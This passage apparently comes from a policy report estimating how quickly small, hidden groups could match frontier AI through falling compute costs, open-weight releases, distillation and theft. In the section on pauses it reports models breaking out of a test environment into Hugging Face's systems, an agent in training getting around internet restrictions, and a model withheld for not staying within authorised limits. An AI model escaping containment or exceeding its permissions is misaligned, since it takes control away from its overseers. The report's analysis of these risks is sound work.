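The leaders may stop growing, and the group may not stay small. The next table starts with a group that has $1 million, a leader that spends $500 million, and E at 4.47, then changes one assumption at a time.

| What happens | Years until the group matches today's frontier | Leader's effective compute by then, as a multiple of the group's | Lag after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year | 4.2 | 90,000 | grows by 0.46 years a year |
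| Leader's spending stops growing | 4.2 | 500 | stays at 4.2 years |
| Leader's capability stops rising | 4.2 | 1 | none |
| Group's budget doubles every year, leader's grows 3.5-fold | 2.8 | 2,400 | grows by 0.20 years a year |

**The leader's spending stops growing.** According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI can grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but scaling further would require an economic transformation, which is a reason to expect a slowdown. If the leader's spending stays at $500 million, it remains 500 times the group's. Better chips and methods still keep improving the leader's models.

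Even after the leader stops spending more, the group's lag keeps growing from 2.3 to 4.2 years, exactly as it would if the leader hadn't stopped, because the group is still catching up to models that the leader trained before then. The lag becomes constant only when the group matches the model that the leader has today.

**The leader's capability stops rising.** A government could try to cause this by forbidding anyone to train a better model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a milder measure, controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. It follows an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for such pacing.

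Under a complete freeze, the group with $1 million catches up with the frontier after 4.2 years, but many others do so sooner. A company with $100 million needs only about 13 months. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that if frontier capabilities spread widely, regulators may need the compliance of many actors or may have to enforce the rules through hardware. A freeze lasting several years would create that problem unless it also slowed improvements in chips or methods.

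A freeze might well slow the improvement in methods, since the leaders discover many of the methods that others use. If it cut that improvement from threefold to 1.57-fold a year, the group would wait 7.3 years.

**The group's budget grows.** If the budget is multiplied by h each year, the wait becomes

$$T = \frac{\ln(F/B)}{\ln E + \ln h}$$

With a budget that doubles every year, the group matches today's frontier after 2.8 years, when it is spending $7 million. Its lag still grows, because the leader's budget grows faster. The lag stays constant only if h equals g.

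A single large donation that raises a budget from $1 million to $10 million shortens the lag by 0.84 years, but the leader's growth cancels this gain in 1.8 years.

### Why the lag can grow while the spending ratio falls

Suppose the leader's spending stays at $500 million and the group's budget rises by 20% a year from $1 million. After 3.7 years the group has about $2 million, and the leader spends about 255 times as much as the group, down from 500 times. But the group has only just matched the frontier of 3.7 years earlier, so its lag has grown from 2.3 to 3.7 years.

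This happens because the spending ratio measures the gap in effective compute, while the lag measures how long the leader took to cross that gap. A leader that multiplies its effective compute by 15.6 every year crosses a 500-fold gap in 2.3 years. If its spending is constant, it takes 4.2 years, because only better chips and methods increase its effective compute.

A short lag can mean either that the follower is close to the leader or that the leader is advancing very fast. At any given ratio of the leader's spending to the follower's, a leader that raises its budget faster is fewer years ahead, even though the ratio then grows faster.

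The lag can also be misleading when capability stops rising. Just before the group matches the frozen frontier, its model is as capable as the leader's was 4.2 years earlier, so its lag is 4.2 years. A very small improvement then brings the model level with the frontier, and the lag falls to zero.

The waiting time is more useful for assessing a threat that depends on a fixed capability. The effective-compute ratio is more useful when the group's model competes against the leader's, although how much of a performance advantage the ratio gives depends on how performance is measured.

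### Which assumption matters most

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others at their starting values: $500 million, $1 million, 1.49 for chips, 3 for methods and 3.5 for the growth in the leader's spending.

| Assumption | Range | Wait | Lag today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in methods and data | 2 to 50 a year | 5.7 to 1.4 years | 2.7 to 1.1 years |
| Group's budget | $1 million to $10 million | 4.2 to 2.6 years | 2.3 to 1.4 years |
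| Cost of today's frontier run | $250 million to $2 billion | 3.7 to 5.1 years | 2.0 to 2.8 years |
| Improvement in chips | 1.2 to 1.49 a year | 4.9 to 4.2 years | 2.5 to 2.3 years |
| Growth in the leader's spending | 2.4 to 4 a year | no effect | 2.6 to 2.2 years |

The rate of progress in methods affects the forecast by far the most. Its range here is Epoch AI's 80% interval. A precise figure for the cost of the newest models would narrow the forecast much less than a reliable measurement of progress in methods.

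Growth in the leader's spending doesn't affect the wait, because the group is trying to match a model that already exists, but it does affect what the leader has by the time the group succeeds. After 4.2 years, 2.4-fold growth a year multiplies the leader's budget by 38, and fourfold growth a year multiplies it by 315.

### An earlier forecast

Scharre (2024) made a similar calculation in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He assumed that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. These rates correspond to yearly factors of 1.39 and 2.69, so his E is about 3.7.

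| Frontier model of | Cost when new | Later cost of the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | $50 million | $4 million in 2024, $250,000 in 2026 |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | $30 million in 2029, $2 million in 2031 |
| 2028 | about $10 billion | $160 million in 2031, $10 million in 2033 |

His dates for today's frontier are later than most of those above, mainly because he starts from a run three times as expensive. With his figures, the formula gives 3.8 years for the cost to fall to $10 million and 5.5 years for it to fall to $1 million.

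The forecast's accuracy is hard to judge. The published repetitions stop at GPT-3, so they don't test his forecast of $250,000 for a model as good as GPT-4. The most expensive run with a public estimate cost a third of the $1.5 billion he forecast for 2026, but the newest closed models could be closer to it. His 95% interval for improvement in methods is 1.9- to 4.8-fold a year, which looks too narrow now that several estimates lie above it.

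Scharre also considered a scenario in which the doubling time for the cost of a frontier run lengthens by 1.5 months every year. A run then costs $1.2 billion in 2027 and $4.3 billion in 2030. At the rates he assumes, a group with $10 million could match the 2030 model about 4.6 years later.

He reached much the same view of leaders and followers as Pilz and colleagues, and said the spread of capabilities could be delayed if leading companies keep their methods private or if some actors can't get the newest chips.

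Even without export controls, a hidden group could be left without new chips if it avoids large cloud companies for fear of attracting attention and relies on equipment it already has. Only better methods would then reduce its costs, and the wait for the cost to fall to $1 million would rise from 4.2 to 5.7 years.

### What the formula leaves out

This estimate omits several costs, most of which make the wait longer. The $500 million is an amortised cost, and renting costs about twice as much, which adds 0.46 years. If the $1 million must also cover trial runs and failures, leaving only a quarter for the final run, the wait grows by another 0.93 years. Together, the two corrections raise the wait from 4.2 to 5.5 years, or from 2.8 to 3.8 years if methods improve sixfold.

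Engineers' pay doesn't fall when computing gets cheaper. As the price of the final run falls towards $1 million, salaries and data will take up a larger share of a small group's budget. Below some level, cheaper computing will hardly help, because even the $10,000 run in 2034 would need someone who knew how to do it.

The formula also uses the same value of E for everyone. If the leaders keep their best methods private and the group's own methods improve only 1.57-fold a year, the group waits 7.3 years. If the leaders' methods still improve threefold a year, the group's lag also grows by 0.69 years each year.

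The rate may also depend on the size of the run. Ho and colleagues suggest that the compute needed for a given capability might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they didn't have enough data to test this. The experiments with LSTMs and transformers also suggest it. In the 4.2-year example, the group's run would use about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a rate based on the largest runs might be somewhat too fast for it.

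Uneven progress in chips and methods could also make the date earlier or later. The training run may take several months, and the group needs time to learn and test the methods that make it affordable.

The main omission on the other side is that a group can get a capable model without training one from scratch. If a developer releases a model that matches today's frontier, the group can download it instead of waiting for training costs to fall.

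## Whether frontier spending can keep growing

A small group with a fixed budget falls further behind each year because the leaders keep raising theirs. According to the Epoch AI figures used so far, frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and its cost grows 3.5-fold, but cost estimates for individual training runs from GPT-3 to Grok 4 imply that cost grows closer to threefold a year.

It is unclear whether this continued in 2026, because the largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from July 2025. If the trend held, the largest run at the end of 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4.

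The supply of chips has grown more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest runs therefore take up a growing share of the world's chips, and that share can't grow forever.

### How long runs can outgrow the supply of chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were operating at the end of 2025. At 25% utilisation, they could perform about 1.25 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, or 250 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of this annual capacity would double every year, and after about eight years a single run would need every AI chip in the world for a year.

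A developer would run out of its own chips much sooner. If it had 15% of the world's chips and could use half of their time for one run, it would reach its limit in a little over four years, around the start of 2030.

Developers can postpone this by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. In an example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's stock triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

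Longer training runs also contribute to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year and expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Beyond some length, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

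A developer can also move chips from other work to training. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argued that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years even if growth in total compute slowed. Final training runs take 10 to 23% of research compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied, but raising the share from 10% to 50% would by itself provide only one year of fivefold growth and would leave less compute for the experiments that improve training methods.

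### Revenue and capital

If the cost of the largest training run kept growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it would reach about $260 billion in mid-2030. At the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found for the years since 2016, it would reach $40 billion.

Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have no more spare chips to take over, fourfold growth in their compute would require this investment to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

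Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show how one leading AI company pays for its growth. Its revenue was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The last increase was 47%. A year of growth at that quarterly rate would multiply revenue by 4.6, though many reports called the increase a slowdown.

Anthropic's costs rose too. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed much of the loss to $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Short-term capacity costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year commitments.

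Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, under arrangements running until 2045. Spread evenly, that would be about $47 billion a year, not much more than the company's current rate of almost $40 billion. If most of it falls due in the next few years, the annual cost over that period will be far higher. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending, and could struggle to meet its commitments if demand for its products is close to saturation.

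Investors have been willing to cover the gap so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The long run is harder to judge, because companies with hundreds of billions in revenue don't usually triple it every year.

### Power, chip production and data

Warnings about limits have often come too early. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in the early 2020s that progress would have to rely less on increasing compute, but developers went on increasing it. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues extrapolated that AI supercomputers would need a gigawatt of power by 2029, and the largest data centres are already close to that.

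**Power and construction.** The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens before Hyperion reaches that size, the record will have grown only about 2.2-fold a year. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those sites need power too. Woodward and Rogoyski also point to growing public resistance, citing a survey in which opposition to local data centres in the United States rose by 12 points in four months.

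Bigger projects take longer to prepare. In an article on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent up to $30 million of computing almost immediately, while a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Epoch AI therefore expected a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030. A small group doesn't face this limit because it can rent all the computing it needs.

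The leaders' spending hasn't slowed as predicted. The article assumed that OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's *AI scaling* now reports threefold annual growth in spending.

**Chips and memory.** Woodward and Rogoyski report shortages of AI chips and the memory they use, and the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. But production can still rise quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Its third-quarter shipments equalled the computing power of 2 million H100s, a tenth of what all chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

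Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that there would be enough chips in 2030 for a training run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, with a central estimate of 9 × 10²⁹. If training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030, which is above the central estimate but within the range.

Training text could run out before chips do. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model needs about 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, may need 240 per parameter. A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then require 400 trillion tokens, compared with about 115 trillion under the Chinchilla rule. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including low-quality pages.

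Developers can train on the same text about five times without losing much. But if compute grows fivefold a year and data grows in proportion to the model, the need for text rises about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, five passes through the whole archive would last only another year or so. Images, video, synthetic text and reinforcement learning could extend this considerably, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how far.

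### What a profit-seeking developer would spend

A developer may stop increasing its budget before it reaches a physical limit, simply because a bigger model wouldn't earn enough. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a company that chooses the size of its model and the amount of training data to maximise profit. Its computing cost is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{6nd + 2nt}{E}$$

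where n is the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens, t the number of tokens it sells to customers, and E the number of operations a dollar buys. The first term pays for training and the second for inference. A better model attracts more customers and so commands a higher price, but each improvement in quality takes more parameters and data than the last.

Whether frontier spending can keep growing depends on how much more customers will pay for quality. In the case that Hao and Merrill treat as a reasonable default, the fastest profitable growth in training spending is the yearly improvement in chips multiplied by the yearly improvement in methods. They use 1.37 and 3, which gives 4.1-fold a year. They compare this with the fivefold growth in training compute and conclude that developers are spending too much.

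That comparison mixes units, because the limit of 4.1 is for dollars and the factor of five is for operations. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, which is within the limit, so the default version doesn't show that current growth is unprofitable.

If chips stopped improving, the units would no longer matter, because spending would grow in proportion to compute. The limit would then be threefold a year in the default version and 4.66-fold in the most generous one, where the price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality. (The paper's formula actually gives 4.8.) Fivefold growth in compute would exceed both limits.

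Even this result depends on the disputed rate of progress in methods. At the middle rate of sixfold a year, the default limit would also be sixfold, and fivefold growth could be profitable with no improvement in chips. A shortage of data would be more serious, because with a fixed stock of text, making a model larger soon stops helping. Better chips then make the best training run cheaper instead of bigger.

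The theory also assumes a monopoly and leaves out the possibility that better models speed up research. Competition could push spending above the theory's optimum, since a company that falls behind may lose its customers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that efficiency gains are a reason to invest more. In a 2025 essay that Hao and Merrill quote, he says that lower prices lead to much more use and that the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises. He therefore sees no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. Hao and Merrill note his obvious interest, but their theory supports part of his argument, because spending more on training can be worthwhile when each dollar buys more quality.

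The evidence is mixed on how much customers value better models. Anthropic's revenue suggests that they will pay very large sums for models that can do more of their work. But in Zhu's price index, a better model cost only moderately more than a worse one at any one time.

Epoch AI said on its November 2026 dashboard that the growth in compute, cost and data-centre size appears set to continue through 2030. In May, it had called the growth in compute unsustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon. Both can be true if developers can sustain the growth until about 2030 by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Some slowdown before then seems likely, because lengthening training runs and devoting a larger share of compute to training will both add less growth after 2027.

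If the largest runs grew only as fast as chip sales, their compute would rise 2.5-fold a year and their cost about 1.7-fold. A small group with a fixed budget would fall about 0.26 years further behind each year instead of 0.46, assuming chips and methods improve as in the earlier example.

### Pauses, withheld models and lasting caps

In 2026, developers also paused or delayed some training for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning and a delay until 28 August to its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, after an agent in training got around internet restrictions,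 OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

A short pause in frontier training hardly helps a small group catch up. At the rates used earlier, the group needs about 1.8 years to match one year of frontier progress, so a two-week pause would let it close about eight days of a gap of more than two years. A six-month pause could matter a great deal to a rival developer that was six months behind.

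The pauses don't seem to have reduced spending either, since Anthropic's compute bill rose sharply in the quarter that included them.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Governments can also force a model off the market. On 12 June, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the American government told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

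When a developer withholds its best model, the best model on the market may be easier for followers to match, but the withheld one is not. Followers can't study it or train on its outputs, while the developer can still learn from it and may be able to use it for research. Withholding a model is therefore more likely to slow followers down than to help them catch up.

A small group could catch up with the frontier only if there were a lasting cap on capability. A cap on spending or training compute would not be enough. Under a capability cap, the group with $1 million in the earlier example would catch up after about four years.

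In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed measures short of a cap: outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. If these measures slowed the growth of the leaders' budgets, small groups would still fall behind, but more slowly.

### What a slowdown would do to progress

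The same slowdown could also delay the small group. Whitfill and colleagues, whose data on task length appeared earlier, built a model in which compute improves AI twice: it trains larger models, and it runs the experiments that lead to better methods. If Y is the length of task a model can complete half the time, and R is a developer's total compute for research and training, then

$$\frac{d \log Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d \log R}{dt}$$

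where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of task length.

They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models that complete month-long tasks half the time then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Models that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than they would on the old trend, because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

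Slower growth in compute would matter to a small group mainly because it would slow the improvement in methods. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year, the improvement in methods in this model would fall from 3-fold to about 1.7-fold a year. The group with $1 million would then wait about 6.6 years to match today's frontier, instead of 4.2. It would fall behind the frontier more slowly but reach any fixed level of capability later.

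The model assumes that experimental compute, rather than research labour, limits progress in methods. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues instead that AI researchers could well keep improving methods without more compute. The dates also already look late. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a task Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. One success doesn't establish a 50% success rate, but it suggests that the starting trend was too slow.

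### Figures that would show the growth has ended

The computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.49 each year, so total computing power would keep growing for a while even if spending stayed constant. The table shows how fast each measure would grow in that case.

| Measure | Recent yearly growth | Yearly growth with constant spending |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest runs | 5-fold | about 1.5-fold |
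| Cost of the largest runs | 3.5-fold | none |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | about 1.5-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | about 1.5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | none |

One weak quarter would prove little. Epoch AI sees some signs that chip sales have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. A full year of figures close to those in the right-hand column would be much stronger evidence.

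Revenue could give an earlier warning. It has to rise by about 37% a quarter to keep pace with costs that grow 3.5-fold a year, and Anthropic's rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Chip rental prices would help identify the cause of a slowdown. If chip sales slowed while rents rose, the cause would be limited supply, but if both fell, it would be lower demand from developers. Cancelled data centres would be another early sign, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

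## How methods and finished models reach smaller groups

The waiting times so far apply to a small group that trains its own model from scratch. The group can avoid most of the training cost if somebody else has trained a good enough model and the group can get a copy of it or learn from it.

| Channel | What the group gets | How soon | Best position it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | a finished model | the day of release | level with the released model |
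| Distillation | part of a stronger model's ability | once the stronger model is on sale, plus training time | usually somewhat behind the stronger model |
| Theft or leak | a finished model or private methods | at any time, even before release | level with the owner on that day |
| Published methods | a recipe without a model | months, plus training time | ahead, if the group adds a better idea of its own |

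Epoch AI points out that a follower who has caught up is better placed to overtake later, and a group could apply its own discovery to a model it has downloaded.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight release suits a hidden group best. Anyone can download the model, strip out its safeguards and run it on private machines, where the developer can't monitor it or take it back.

The best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

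For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent day on which the frontier model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted the open model as level with the frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

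That is a lenient test. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore at the low end of what the data support. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the newer study covers only five months.

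Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills separately. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so they are easier to get through than a well-protected company's real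 network.

The narrowing may not have lasted. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. AISI had warned that its own result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

Other measures give similar lags. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, based on how long a person would take to do the hacking tasks that models can do. Epoch AI also tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

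| Source | What was compared | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | general capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | hacking | early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
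| Epoch AI | furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |

All of these figures measure how much older a closed model is than the open model that matches it, not how long an open model will take to match today's best closed one. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

The gap is probably larger than the general indexes show. Epoch AI notes that leading developers don't always release their best models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests.

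How Kimi K3 compares with the leading models depends on the test. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But K3 was far behind the best closed models in the British and American government tests described earlier.

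### Rich followers and small groups

Large companies make the leading open-weight models, so these lags do not measure what a small group could achieve by training its own models.

The mistake is easy to make because their final training runs are surprisingly cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Renting that much compute costs about $13 million at the middle values of Denain and Wu's formula. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 would each cost between $9 million and $10 million. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which was six and a half months older and took an estimated 86 times as much compute.

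That is less than half the 1.4-year lag that the earlier formula gave for a group with $10 million at the cautious rate of progress. Part of the difference arises because the comparison uses Grok 4, which Epoch AI thinks was inefficient for its size. The rest probably comes from the experiments, data and experienced engineers that these companies had already paid for.

The low training costs reported for DeepSeek's models also exclude this preparation. MiniMax, a company of similar rank, spent about $190 million on research compute and staff in nine months of 2025, 19 times the maximum budget in this report's definition of a small group.

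A small group with $10 million could therefore pay for a final run like DeepSeek's but probably couldn't get DeepSeek's result from it. If its methods were ten times less efficient, then at the cautious rate it would have to wait another year and a half for costs to fall far enough. A group that downloads DeepSeek's model gets the benefit of all this preparation for free.

### Running a downloaded model

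The group still needs hardware to run the model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to fit on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 (under $2,500), matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used four measures, including two exams and a ranking based on people's votes. Developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

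Epoch AI hasn't published an update, but its index includes Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model released in February 2026. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits in the card's 32 gigabytes. It scored between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which came out 12 and 10 months earlier, although its score is very uncertain. One case can't establish a trend, but this one gives no sign that the lag has shrunk.

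A forecast reported by AI Engineer (2026) implies a longer wait. Ahmad Osman, who runs models on his own hardware, expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, so a single card would be about two years behind the frontier at hacking. Osman calls his forecast conservative and says a model with 27 billion parameters now beats the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion.

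The largest open-weight models don't fit on one graphics card. Their weights take up about a terabyte, so just holding them would take 32 gaming cards, costing about $80,000. Many of these models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. This makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need, because the next token may require different parameters.

Speed depends on how quickly the chip can read its memory:

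$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory speed}}{\text{data read per token}}$$

The RTX 5090, a gaming card, can read 1,792 gigabytes a second from its memory, according to the AI bench's *Dual RTX 5090* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so at 8 bits per parameter, 37 gigabytes must be read for every token. If several of these cards split the model between them and worked in turn, they could generate at most about 48 tokens a second for one user. That is fast enough for a conversation but slow for an AI agent that has to write millions of tokens. Data-centre chips have faster memory and better links between them, and they can serve many requests each time they read the weights.

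A group with a million dollars could still run the largest open models. The 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold those models. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each costs about $280,000 a year.

Someone who downloads a model pays nothing for its training, and using it can be cheap too. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

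### Distillation

When the best model is closed, other developers can still train their own models on its outputs. How much of its capability transfers depends on the size of the model being trained. Epoch AI gives results for four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
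| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student comes close to its teacher on the easier mathematics but falls well behind on the other tests. A group that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more through distillation than a group that wants a generally capable model. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Followers probably still need to do their own reinforcement learning to get models that reason well across many kinds of task.

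In 2026, Anthropic accused its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from exchanges with Claude, while roughly 4 billion is enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much worse at exploiting software flaws than the leading American models. If the teacher model refused requests to exploit such flaws, its outputs would contain little for a student model to learn from.

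Developers can respond by cutting off customers who copy their models, or by selling their best models only to customers they trust. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, expects new enforcement to make large-scale distillation harder, slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but doesn't expect it to stop states. Restricting sales also reduces the developer's revenue. Neither response protects a model whose weights are public, so a small group can still use the best open-weight model as its teacher.

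### Theft and leaks

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, even if the developer decided the model was too dangerous to sell. Barnett points out that models are software and easy to copy.

Someone who steals a model matches its owner only until the owner trains a better one. The thief then has to steal again or improve the stolen model with much less compute. Stolen methods stay useful longer because the thief can apply them to new models, but the thief has to pay to train those models.

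A few dozen people would probably find it much harder than a state would to break into a well-defended company and steal its model. They might not have to, because a leak can make the model available to anyone. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

### How much of the lead is secret

Methods spread even when developers publish few details. A small team of academics came close to reproducing the protein program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but DeepSeek-R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview.

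If the leaders owed their position mainly to secret methods, one leak could let a small group catch up. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam. Whatever advantage a developer's models kept after accounting for compute and date was its "secret sauce". They converted that advantage into compute:

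$$M = 10^{\nu/\beta}$$

Here ν is the developer's advantage in score, β is the gain in score from ten times as much compute, and M is how many times as much compute a typical small developer would need for the same score. Both ν and β are in log-odds, which account for the exam's maximum score. With β at 0.79, M is 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 60 for Microsoft.

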